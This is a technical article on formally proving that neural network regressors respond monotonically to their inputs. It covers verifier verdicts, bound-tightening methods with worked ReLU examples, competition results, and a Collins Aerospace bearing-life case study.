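# Formal verification of monotonicity in neural network regressors

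## Monotonicity properties and the three verdicts

Formal verification of monotonicity in neural network regressors means proving mathematically that a network's numerical prediction never moves in the wrong direction when certain inputs rise. A neural network is a function made up of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which output a label, such as the type of a traffic sign. A regressor outputs a number, such as the distance an aircraft needs to stop or the remaining useful life (RUL) of a bearing, which is the predicted time until it needs replacing.

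Engineers usually know before training which way a regressor's output should move when certain inputs change. More wear does not lengthen a bearing's life, and a wetter runway does not shorten the braking distance. In other fields, a regulator sets the rule. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the examples of credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A good fit to the training examples does not guarantee that the network follows these rules, because its output can rise or fall in unintended ways between those examples. Testing the network on more inputs may reveal a violation, but no number of passed tests rules one out.

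A verifier is a program that analyzes a whole range of inputs at once. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the general task as determining whether a property P holds for a network F at every point of an input set X. For monotonicity, there are two ways to write P.

### Monotonicity over pairs of inputs

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, divide the inputs of a network f into a chosen group and the rest. They take as the domain a box, in which every input may have any value between a lower and an upper limit. The network is monotonic in the chosen inputs if

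> f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every pair x, x′ in the box with x ≤ x′ in each chosen input and x = x′ in every other input.

The full name is partial monotonicity, because the rule does not restrict how the output responds to the remaining inputs. A decreasing rule needs no separate definition, because requiring that predicted life not rise with wear is the same as requiring that −f be monotonic in wear. The inequality permits equality, so a network whose output does not depend on wear satisfies the rule. Monotonicity is therefore no evidence that the predictions are good. A counterexample must violate the inequality strictly. It consists of two concrete input vectors, x and x′, where x is at or below x′ in the chosen inputs and equal to it in the others, but f(x) > f(x′).

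Wurm states the property for a single chosen input. A network that is monotonic in each chosen input separately, everywhere in the box, is also monotonic in all of them together. Raising the chosen inputs one at a time leads from x to x′ through points that all lie inside the box. No step lowers the output, so the output at x′ is at least as high as the output at x.

Varying one input at a time from a single point can miss violations of monotonicity. For example, the function h(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) on the unit square is 0 at the corner (1, 1) and stays at 0 if either input is lowered alone. Lowering both inputs to 0 raises the output to 1, which violates increasing monotonicity, but neither single-input plot through the corner shows this. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a small network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk that an offender will reoffend.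 Training penalized slopes of the wrong sign in 4 of the network's 13 inputs. For one person's record, the plot for each of the four inputs looked monotonic, but there was a counterexample that changed more than one of them at once.

### The slope on each linear piece

Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), as their nonlinear function. A unit is off and outputs 0 when s is negative, and it is on and outputs s unchanged when s is positive. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. The domain therefore divides into finitely many pieces with flat boundaries, and on each piece the output has a constant slope in every input.

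This yields the second form of the property: the slope in each chosen input is zero or more on every piece. It is equivalent to the pair form. If some piece has a negative slope in a chosen input, two points inside that piece, one directly above the other in that input, are a counterexample. If no piece has one, then a point moving upwards crosses a finite number of pieces and climbs or stays level in each. A ReLU network has no jumps, so the output loses nothing at the borders. (A path that runs exactly along a border is the limit of paths just beside it.)

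*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) turns the equivalence into an algorithm. The algorithm goes through all the pieces that cover the domain, finds the sign of the relevant coefficient on each, and checks that the signs agree. It also identifies the pieces where any violation occurs. The drawback is that a network of realistic size can have an enormous number of pieces.

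For a network with one hidden layer, Liu and colleagues write out the slope explicitly. If f(x) is a sum of terms aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), then its slope in input ℓ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ,ℓ over the units that are on at x. Verification then means finding the smallest value this sum takes anywhere in the box. If that value is zero or more, the network is monotonic in that input. A proven lower bound of zero or more is also enough, so the exact minimum isn't needed.

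The slope form is easier for many tools than the pair form because it involves one input point instead of two and needs no ordering between points. But it requires a slope to exist, and an input that can only be "dry" or "wet" has none. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* formulates monotonicity so that it also works on such discrete inputs. With smooth activation functions, the slope exists everywhere but varies continuously, so there are no pieces of constant slope to enumerate. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) describes RecurJac, a method that computes guaranteed bounds on each partial derivative over a region of inputs.

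### Local and global properties

A global monotonicity property covers the whole input domain, while a local one covers a range around one input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. One set of problems, from Collins Aerospace, contains three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. Its monotonicity properties are local, and each covers shifts of between 5% and 20% from a point in the test data.

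Such ranges cover very little of the domain. The Collins networks have between 400 and 800 inputs. With 400 inputs, a box one fifth as wide as the domain in each input fills 0.2⁴⁰⁰ of the volume, or about one part in 10²⁸⁰, so no feasible number of boxes could cover a meaningful share. Real sensor readings also occupy a tiny part of the domain, so in practice the local ranges need to represent only the operational design domain, the set of inputs that the system is meant to meet in use. Whether they do still has to be argued. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace global properties of a bearing-life estimator with local ones at the points of a test dataset. They leave to future work both the empirical evidence for this reduction and an analytical bound on the error it introduces, and without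 such a bound, proving all the local properties does not prove the global ones.

Some properties fall in between, such as what Liu and colleagues call individual monotonicity. It fixes one point of the pair at a given x and lets the other range over every point in the box that is smaller than x in the chosen inputs and equal to x in the rest. This makes verification much simpler, because f(x) is then a known number and only one point is unknown. It also weakens the property, because individual monotonicity at x does not rule out a violation between two points that both differ from x.

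### Valid, invalid and unknown

A query to a verifier consists of one network, one input range and one output condition. The verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Valid* means it has proved the property for every input in the range. *Invalid* means it has found a counterexample. *Unknown* means it has done neither.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) frames verification as an optimisation problem, which shows why there are three verdicts rather than two. The output condition is expressed as a quantity that must be zero or more. For monotonicity, this can be the slope or the difference f(x′) − f(x). If m is the smallest value of this quantity over the input range, the property is true when m is zero or more and false when m is negative. A verifier can rarely compute m exactly, so it derives a lower bound by reasoning and gets an upper bound by running the network on an actual input.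 A lower bound of zero or more proves the property, and an input that gives a negative value refutes it. If the lower bound is negative but every input tried so far has given zero or more, m could lie on either side of zero, and the property is neither proved nor refuted.

The lower bound usually comes from an over-approximation, a computed set that contains every output the network can produce on the range, and usually more. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes the common technique, abstract interpretation, which represents the inputs as a set with a simple shape, passes that set through the network, and evaluates the property on the resulting set. If the resulting set meets the condition, the real outputs do too. Falsification is the search for a counterexample by running the network on chosen or random inputs.

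The competition's problem files describe counterexamples. For monotonicity, a file contains the input range, the ordering of x and x′, and the violation f(x) > f(x′). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the file format a formal meaning, under which a query is satisfiable if some assignment of inputs makes all its statements true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. "Unsat" therefore means that the network is monotone on the input range, although a newcomer would expect the reverse.

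| Verdict | Competition output | What the verifier must have |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | unsat | A proof that covers every input in the range |
| Invalid | sat | One concrete counterexample |
| Unknown | unknown, timeout or error | Neither |

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "valid" rests on the verifier's reasoning. It therefore matters whether the verifier is sound, meaning that it never calls a false property valid. The competition entry SobolBox is not. It samples the network at well-spread points, improves the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and returns "unsat" if the resulting output range contains no violation. This range lies inside the true range, so it can miss violations. SobolBox's developer describes these "unsat" results as high-confidence but unsound.

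A sound method can also be implemented incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results for the tool NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, the winner. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. The largest count, 955 for a new tool called Agate, is partly due to a late bug that garbled the counterexamples it wrote out. False proofs are hard to catch because the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, and a wrong "unsat" is discovered only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. For this reason, the 2026 competition included one set of problems with hidden counterexamples and another whose answers are known by construction.

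A proof may also fail to carry over to the running system. Roy and colleagues note that many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds every result to finite precision. Monotonicity is more vulnerable to rounding than most properties because, wherever the response is flat, the true difference between two outputs is exactly zero, and a rounding error of the wrong sign looks like a violation. The organisers of the 2026 competition re-ran each proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment. As a compromise, if its output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's "unsat".

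Completeness is separate from soundness. A complete verifier would decide every query of its kind, given enough time and memory, whereas an incomplete one may fail to prove a true property however long it runs. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. The competition's scoring still favours caution, with ten points for a correct verdict, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for an incorrect one. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right.

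### Where an unknown comes from

The competition gives zero points to every undecided query, whatever the cause. An engineer has to know the cause to act on the result, because the remedies differ greatly.

Often the bounds are too loose to prove the property and the search finds no counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, has only two stages. It first looks for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most worsens the output condition and returns it to the allowed range whenever it leaves. It then computes bounds with two methods that enclose each layer between linear functions. The second method also adjusts those functions to tighten the bounds. If neither stage succeeds, SuperSimple returns "unknown" and stops, so giving it more time would not help.

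The results suggest that loose bounds hurt proofs more than the search for violations. Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 "sat" results for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 "unsat" results for SuperSimple and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Loose bounds do not explain the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. The search can also fail. Li and colleagues point out that gradient-based attacks are local and easily get stuck at a point where no small step brings the output closer to a violation, even though one exists elsewhere.

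A complete verifier would continue from here, usually by branch and bound, which splits an undecided query into smaller ones and bounds each until all are decided. It typically fails by running out of time or memory. The competition allows about six hours for each set of problems, which came to 116 seconds per query for 186 queries on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. When the proposer of one 2026 benchmark gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per query on six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable, 2,994 of 60,000 queries still timed out, including 14% of those for the worst network. The nnenum team reworked how the tool handles convolutional layers this year to reduce memory use.

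Liu and colleagues express the smallest slope as a problem in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They consider an exact solution impractical when there are around a thousand such variables. But most MILP solvers maintain a valid lower bound on the minimum throughout the run. If that bound has reached zero when time runs out, it proves the property, even if the exact minimum is still unknown.

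Sometimes the verifier cannot process the query because the network or the property contains an operation it does not support. Bright, another tool still in development, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. Agate did not support operations whose output shape depends on the input, and its parser for problem files did not accept strict inequalities such as f(x) > f(x′), the literal statement of a monotonicity violation. An unknown verdict returned for this reason gives no information about the network. The user can then rewrite the query or choose another tool. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced that version 2.0 of the file format comes with a standard command-line interface through which verifiers report what they can handle, which should make that choice easier.

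### A worked example

The smallest interesting case has one input and two ReLU units:

> f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays there, so it is monotonic. It is also a realistic component, since Wurm uses the same pair of units to clamp a value between 0 and 1. Yet a ReLU network without negative weights cannot produce it. Such networks are monotonic by construction, but Liu and colleagues observe that they are also always convex, so their response can steepen but never level off.

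Compare it with a second network that differs in one weight:

> g(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), on the same range.

This one climbs to 1 at x = 1 and then sinks. The pieces and their slopes are as follows.

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Slope of f | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | on | on | 0 | −0.5 |

A verifier starts without this table. Suppose it uses interval bounds, the simplest kind of over-approximation, which replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values and computes these layer by layer. The first unit receives x, which lies in [−1, 2]. The second receives x − 1, which lies in [−2, 1]. Both intervals include negative and positive values, so the verifier cannot determine whether either unit is on or off. The first unit adds 1 to the slope if it is on and 0 if it is off, so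 its contribution lies in [0, 1]. The second subtracts an amount in [0, 1]. The slope of f therefore lies in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The lower bound is −1, so it does not prove monotonicity, but no counterexample exists. The −1 comes from the combination in which the first unit is off and the second is on, which would require x to be below 0 and above 1 at once. No x produces this fourth combination, so it is missing from the table, but the intervals include it because they are computed as if the two units had separate inputs.

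For g, the same step gives [0, 1] − [0, 1.5] = [−1.5, 1]. This interval also contains both negative and positive numbers, so the property is again undecided. At this stage, the bounds do not distinguish a network that satisfies the property from one that violates it. The wider interval for g is not evidence of a violation, because multiplying f by 10 would widen its slope bounds to [−10, 10] while leaving it exactly as monotonic as before.

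The verifier next splits the range at 0. From −1 to 0, the first unit's input is at most 0 and the second's is at most −1, so both units are off and the slope of f is 0. From 0 to 2, the first unit passes its input through unchanged and contributes exactly 1 to the slope. The second unit's input lies in [−1, 1], so it may be on or off, and the slope of f lies in 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1]. The slope is nonnegative on both intervals and f is continuous at 0, so the verdict is valid. The verifier did not need to split at 1, where the slope also changes, because the bound on the second interval was already tight enough.

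In this example, each split replaces an interval with narrower ones inside it. Interval bounds always behave this way, but more elaborate methods may not. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that with α,β-CROWN, a split can leave a subproblem looking worse than the problem it came from, though this was infrequent in its measurements.

The same split does not settle g. The slope is nonnegative on the left half, but on the right half it lies in 1 − [0, 1.5] = [−0.5, 1], which includes negative values. Running the network at two points gives a counterexample. Since g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0.5, the output falls as the input rises, and the verdict is invalid. A verifier would correctly return valid for a local property that fixes one end of the pair at x = 0, even though g is not monotonic. This is because g(0) = 0 and g is never negative between 0 and 2, so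 raising the input from 0 never takes the output below its starting value.

MILP is an alternative to splitting. It gives each unit a switch variable that must be 0 or 1, with linear constraints that tie the switches to x. For f, the solver minimises the first switch minus the second. Only one combination of switches would give −1, and the constraints rule it out, so the exact minimum is 0 and f is valid. Linear relaxation, which takes less computation, also lets the switches take fractional values. The relaxed minimum for f is −0.5, which is an artefact of the relaxation. It improves on the −1 from intervals but still doesn't prove that f is monotonic. For g the relaxed minimum is −1 and the true minimum is −0.5, which is a real slope of the network, so g is not monotonic.

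Last, we apply the pair form to f. We feed x to one copy of the network and x′ to another, with x ≤ x′, and bound the difference f(x′) − f(x). Interval arithmetic places ReLU(x) in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so the output of each copy lies in [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. This bounds the difference by [−1 − 2, 2 − (−1)] = [−3, 3], although it actually lies in [0, 1].

Part of this slack comes from the looseness already seen in the bounds on each copy, whose real outputs fill only [0, 1]. Even if the verifier knew that range exactly, it would still bound the difference by [−1, 1], because interval subtraction ignores that the two copies share their weights and that their inputs are ordered. Splitting does not fix this. When both inputs lie between 0.25 and 0.5, where f(x) = x, the interval for the difference is [−0.25, 0.25]. Halving the cell halves the interval, but its lower end stays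 below zero at every stage, because on this stretch any cell that contains x = x′ also contains pairs in the wrong order. With the slope form of the property, interval arithmetic needed only one split.

A bound that keeps x and x′ as symbols would help. On the stretch from 0 to 1, the difference is x′ − x, and x ≤ x′ is enough to make that zero or more. The file format also matters. VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network, so users had to merge the two copies into a single model before verification, and Roy and colleagues object that this prevents a solver from sharing bounds between them. In version 2.0, users can declare the second network equal to the first. With plain intervals, this avoids bounding the same network twice, but the difference still comes out as [−3, 3].

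## Bearing life: abstract interpretation followed by simulation

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, has built a neural network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and Cofer try to prove that this estimate responds correctly to signs of wear. They first use an over-approximation to prove as many properties as they can, then use simulation to look for counterexamples to the rest.

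The usual evidence for airborne software does not work for a network like this. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise all of it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that no neuron or weight represents a design choice that anyone could trace to a requirement. Tests also reach 100% coverage of a network too easily, and this coverage does not reveal unintended behaviour. A proof about a whole range of inputs might supply some of the missing evidence.

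The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, studied this possibility with Collins in a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance"). Learning assurance is EASA's name for the evidence that a training process has produced a trustworthy model. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project's April 2023 report demonstrates formal methods on a bearing-life estimator used for maintenance on the ground. Cofer's outline of the report lists statistical checks of the data, verification of stability, robustness and monotonicity, and an assessment of the tools' scalability. EASA concluded that formal methods can supply evidence for some key certification objectives, but that the tools need more development to handle models with many inputs. The report deliberately recommends no particular tool.

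EASA used the report as an input to a larger research project on approving machine learning. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft and collision avoidance, but not bearing life. ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard for certifying airborne machine learning, was still in development at the time of Kirov's talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026). It is therefore still unclear how much weight a certification authority would give to a set of proofs that leaves some properties undecided.

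### The estimator and its input

The network's input is a table of numbers. Each row is a condition indicator, a quantity that engineers compute from sensor signals to track a component's health, such as the strength of a bearing's vibration. The columns are successive steps in a time window, so the network receives the recent history of every indicator and not only its latest value. It outputs one number, the remaining useful life.

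*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes three versions of the network, with between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons. Collins trained them on records of a mechanical component degrading during flight. All three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at successive positions in the table. A convolution is a weighted sum plus a constant, like the layers in the earlier example, which helps the verifier. The nonlinear steps are all ReLUs.

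An airline could use the estimate to decide when to renew a lubricant or replace a part. Müller and colleagues add that pilots could use the same function to monitor components in flight, where an error would matter more. In either use, a predicted life that rises as damage grows is dangerous because it could lead people to delay action.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) comes with the trained models, test data and programs that generate the properties, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

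### Stability and monotonicity

Kirov and colleagues formalize two main requirements, stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small disturbance of the input does not produce a large change in the output. (In control theory the word has a different meaning.) Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, write the same kind of requirement for a network f as

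> If every value in x′ differs from the corresponding value in x by less than δ, then f(x′) differs from f(x) by less than ε.

Here δ is the size of the disturbance and ε is the permitted change in the prediction. Pal and colleagues and the competition both call this "robustness". Cofer uses "stability" for disturbances around known data points and "robustness" only for the response to inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain.

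Monotonicity requires that predicted life never rise as an indicator increases if that indicator grows as the bearing deteriorates, and never fall if the indicator shrinks with deterioration. A stable network can still break this rule, because stability permits small changes in either direction. A network can also be monotonic but unstable if its prediction drops sharply after a tiny increase in vibration.

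Because the input is a time window, an indicator might also be monotonic within that window. One that tracks accumulating damage should rise from one time step to the next. In a footnote, Kirov and colleagues distinguish this property from the monotonicity of predicted life in that indicator.

Suppose a vibration indicator reads 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 over three steps. This sequence is monotonic, but that describes the bearing and its sensors, not the network. To test the network, we compare its predictions for this window and another, such as 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, with every other indicator unchanged. The predicted life for the higher readings must not exceed the prediction for the lower ones.

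Both notions matter when we choose which windows to compare. If each reading may rise independently, the range also includes the window 0.50, 0.60, 0.54, in which the vibration jumps and then falls back. Sensor noise might produce such a window, but steadily growing damage would not. A verifier could exclude it by requiring each reading to be at least as high as the one before. This would narrow the range of inputs the proof covers without changing the rule that the predicted life must obey.

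Pal and colleagues test another kind of monotonicity in a network that predicts the life of a turbofan engine. They fit a straight line to successive bounds on the predicted life as the engine ages, and they treat a falling line as a guarantee that the prediction decreases. But the line can fall even when some predictions rise. For example, the line that best fits the predictions 10, 8, 9 and 6 falls by 1.1 per step, although the third prediction is higher than the second. Even a steady fall over time would not show how the network responds to one indicator, because many indicators change at once in a real engine.

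### From a global rule to local queries

Kirov and colleagues replace the global requirement with local properties at the points in the test dataset. They encode these properties as linear constraints, the form that existing verifiers accept.

The following is the simplest such encoding. Take a test window x, an indicator i that rises with damage, and a width δ. Running the network once on x gives the number f(x). The query then concerns every window x′ that satisfies

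> xᵢ,ₜ ≤ x′ᵢ,ₜ ≤ xᵢ,ₜ + δ at each time step t, and x′ⱼ,ₜ = xⱼ,ₜ for every other indicator j,

and the condition to prove is

> f(x′) ≤ f(x).

Each condition on the input is a linear inequality or equation. The output condition is also linear because f(x) is a fixed number, as it was for individual monotonicity in the previous section. A mirror-image query covers windows in which the indicator is lower than in x and requires the predicted life to be at least f(x).

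The width δ must be fixed before x′ varies. Pal and colleagues print the quantifiers in the other order, so that for every x′ there is some δ for which the implication holds. Read literally, that formula is true of every network, because for any x′ above x, a δ smaller than the gap between them puts x′ outside the range and the implication holds trivially.

Local monotonicity is harder to prove than stability in one respect, because the verifier's upper bound must be exact. The range includes x, where the output is f(x), so the highest output on the range is at least f(x), and the property holds only if the two are equal. For stability, a looser bound can be enough. If the permitted change is 10 hours and the network's largest real change is 3, a bound that overestimates the change by 5 hours still succeeds. An engineer can give monotonicity a similar margin by tolerating a very small rise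 in predicted life, or by starting the range slightly above x, which helps if the prediction has already fallen by that point.

Local proofs do not establish the global rule, but a single counterexample at a test point disproves it if both windows could occur in service.

### Star sets

Kirov and colleagues do not name their verifier in the abstract and call it only state of the art. Their references include NNV (Neural Network Verification) and Marabou, and NNV is more likely to be the one they used. Pal and colleagues explain that NNV can compute an over-approximation layer by layer, which matches the first step of the Collins method. According to Müller and colleagues, Marabou turns a query into a constraint problem and solves it completely, so it would have less need for a separate search for counterexamples. Pal and colleagues also extend NNV to predictors of remaining life and refer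 to the ForMuLA report for the mathematics of monotonicity.

NNV represents a set of possible values as a star set. It consists of a center c, some basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear constraints on m variables α₁ to αₘ. The set contains every point

> x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose variables satisfy the constraints. A box is a simple star in which each basis vector points along one input and each variable has a lower and an upper limit. Further constraints can cut the box into other shapes with flat sides. For example, one constraint is enough to say that the second reading in a window is no lower than the first.

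The verifier propagates stars through weighted sums exactly. It multiplies the center and basis vectors by the layer's weights, adds the layer's constants to the center, and leaves the variables and their constraints unchanged. Pal and colleagues prove this for fully connected and convolutional layers. The Collins networks contain only these layers and ReLUs, so all the looseness in the final set comes from the ReLUs.

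A ReLU causes no loss either if its input has the same sign throughout the set. The difficult case is a unit whose input s can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the unit then has a bend at zero. The verifier introduces a new variable r for the unit's output and requires that

> r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, and r ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities enclose the bent graph in a triangle. The triangle contains every output the unit can produce, so the method is sound, but it also contains many outputs the unit cannot produce. These extra points result from keeping a single star. An exact method would split the star at the bend and follow both halves, but thirty undecided units could then produce more than a billion stars.

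Finally, the verifier finds the highest output in the last star. This is a linear program, which is an MILP without the integer variables, and solvers handle it quickly. If the maximum is at most f(x), the local property holds.

A small network shows the advantage over plain intervals. Let w be a normalized measure of wear, in which negative values mean less wear than average, and let predicted life be

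> L(w) = 1 − ReLU(w) + ReLU(w − 1).

Predicted life L stays at 1 until wear w reaches 0, falls to 0 at w = 1, and remains there. Suppose the test point is w = 0.5, where L is 0.5, and wear may rise to 2. On this range the first unit is always on and outputs w. The input to the second unit lies between −0.5 and 1, so that unit may be on or off.

With intervals, the first unit lies in [0.5, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. The upper bound on predicted life is then 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which does not prove the property, because it combines the lowest wear for the first unit with the highest wear for the second. The star keeps the relation between the units by limiting r to at most (w − 0.5)/1.5, so r must be 0 when w is 0.5. The output 1 − w + r is therefore at most 2/3 − w/3, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at w = 0.5. This bound is tight, and the property holds.

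### What simulation adds

The over-approximation can prove a property but normally cannot refute one, because if the highest output in the star is above f(x), the excess may come from the triangles rather than the network. Kirov and colleagues therefore follow the over-approximation with simulation-based falsification, which returns either "invalid" or nothing.

Three queries on small networks show how the steps combine. Two of them concern L. The third concerns

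> V(w) = 1 − ReLU(w) + 2·ReLU(w − 1),

for which predicted life falls to 0 at w = 1 and then climbs back to 1 at w = 2.

| Query | Predicted life at the test point | Star set's upper bound | Result of simulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, wear from 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not needed | valid |
| V, wear from 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 | predicted life is 1 at w = 2 | invalid |
| L, wear from −1 to 2 | 1 | 4/3 | no prediction above 1 | unknown |

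The last property is true, but the two steps cannot prove it. Both units are undecided on the wider range. At w = 0 the triangle for the second unit permits an output of 1/3, although the real output is 0, and this produces the bound of 4/3. More simulation would not help because no counterexample exists. Splitting the range at 0 would help, because predicted life is exactly 1 on the left half, and on the right half the star gives an upper bound of 1 − w/2, which never exceeds 1.

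A property can also remain unknown because it is false but simulation missed the violation. If violations fill a fraction p of the range, the chance that n independent random runs all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, a thousand runs miss them about 37% of the time. The fraction can be much smaller when many readings vary. If a violation occurs only when ten readings are all in the top tenth of their ranges, it fills one part in ten billion, and a million random runs have only a 0.01% chance of hitting it. Searches that follow the network's slope do better than random ones, but they can get stuck.

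Kirov and colleagues say they added simulation as a second step to make the analysis more complete and scalable. Simulation changes some verdicts from unknown to invalid, but the combined method is still incomplete in the strict sense. The order of the steps doesn't affect the verdicts, because a sound method never proves a property that has a counterexample, but it does affect how much computation the analysis needs.

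An over-approximation can refute a property by itself if the whole computed set violates the output condition. Pal and colleagues' turbofan results appear to contain many such cases. They required the predicted life to stay within 10 of the true value under sensor noise, and only 13 of 100 time steps passed with noise on a single reading. Their second measure, which gives partial credit when the computed range overlaps the permitted one, was also 13%, so the ranges for the other 87 steps had practically no overlap with the permitted values. Loose bounds therefore do not explain these failures, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true life poorly. An over-approximation cannot refute the local monotonicity query above in this way, because the computed set always contains f(x), which satisfies the condition.

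### Run times

In their abstract, Kirov and colleagues report that numerical results confirm that the approach is applicable, but the abstract doesn't include run times or counts of valid, invalid and unknown properties. The turbofan study gives some idea of how long verification with star sets takes on a similar network. The input to that study's network has 17 features over 30 time steps, or 510 numbers. Pal and colleagues used a computer with a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory and averaged the time per query over 100 consecutive windows.

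| Readings that may vary | Free inputs | Lowest noise level | Highest noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, last time step | 1 | 1.1 s | 1.3 s |
| All features, last time step | 17 | 9.7 s | 11.2 s |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 | 32.9 s | 108.1 s |
| All features, all time steps | 510 | omitted as too costly | omitted as too costly |

These queries concern robustness, but their times are still relevant to monotonicity because most of the work is computing the output set, which does not depend on the condition the verifier checks at the end. The times exclude simulation.

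When only a few readings vary, verification time depends more on how many vary than on how wide their ranges are. Raising the noise from its lowest level to its highest adds about 20% to the time for a single reading, but more than triples it when one feature varies over the whole window. This is probably because wider ranges leave more ReLUs undecided, and each undecided ReLU adds a variable and three constraints to the star. The slowdown is a problem for bearing life, where the natural monotonicity query raises an indicator throughout its window. Raising all the readings by the same amount would take less computation, since the star would start with only one variable, but a proof would cover only uniform shifts.

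Pal and colleagues left out the last row partly because they thought noise was unlikely to affect every feature for so long. Monotonicity queries also rarely need to let every input vary, because the rule holds the other indicators fixed. The scaling difficulty that EASA reports is more serious for stability, where any reading may be disturbed.

### The space between test points

The reduction to test points still lacks an error bound. A simple bound would assume that every window in the domain lies within a distance r of some test window, and that the predicted life changes by at most K per unit of distance. For any pair x and x′, where x′ has a higher vibration reading, let z be the test window nearest to x, and let z′ be z with the same increase added. If the verifier has proved the local property over a range that includes z′, then f(z′) ≤ f(z).

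Each window of the original pair lies within r of its counterpart, so its prediction differs by at most Kr. Together these give

> f(x′) ≤ f(x) + 2Kr.

The network may then break the rule between test points, but only by a limited amount. If K is 20 hours per unit and r is 0.1, predicted life can rise by no more than 4 hours. This guarantee is weaker than monotonicity, but it may be enough for planning maintenance.

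In practice, both r and K are hard to keep small. Test windows are sparse in a space of 400 to 800 dimensions, so r is likely to be large, and guaranteed bounds on K that are quick to compute tend to be far above the network's actual slopes. The distance r also has to hold for the bearing's future windows, not just those in the dataset.

In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière (2025), another Collins researcher, divides the whole input space into regions and uses abstract interpretation to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, he samples or generates new data and divides the region further. The property is accuracy rather than monotonicity, but if the true quantity is monotonic and the network's error never exceeds e, the prediction cannot move in the wrong direction by more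 than 2e.

Clavière restricts this method to functions with few inputs and well-defined limits. Splitting each of 400 inputs just once would produce 2⁴⁰⁰ regions, so the method suits small avionics functions better than a bearing estimator whose input is a long window of many indicators.

### Counterexamples outside the operational design domain

A counterexample may be mathematically correct and still describe a bearing that could not exist. Cong Liu, an engineer at Collins, argues in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are not meaningful for certification. Liu attributes many of them to the usual way of describing the domain, in which engineers take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. This treats the inputs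 as independent, although sensor readings in an aircraft are often strongly correlated.

Suppose a bearing's vibration and temperature both run from 0 to 1 and usually rise together. The box of all combinations includes maximum vibration at minimum temperature, which the bearing may never produce. The training data has no examples there, so the network's output is largely arbitrary. A monotonicity violation in that corner is therefore weak evidence of how the network will behave in service.

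If the property is valid on the whole box, it is also valid on any smaller domain inside it, so the box is too cautious rather than unsafe. However, some invalid results concern impossible inputs, and some unknown results arise because the verifier has to cover regions that do not matter. Ranges around test points reduce this problem, since each starts from a real window, but they do not remove it. Raising one indicator by 20% while the rest stay fixed can produce a combination that no bearing shows.

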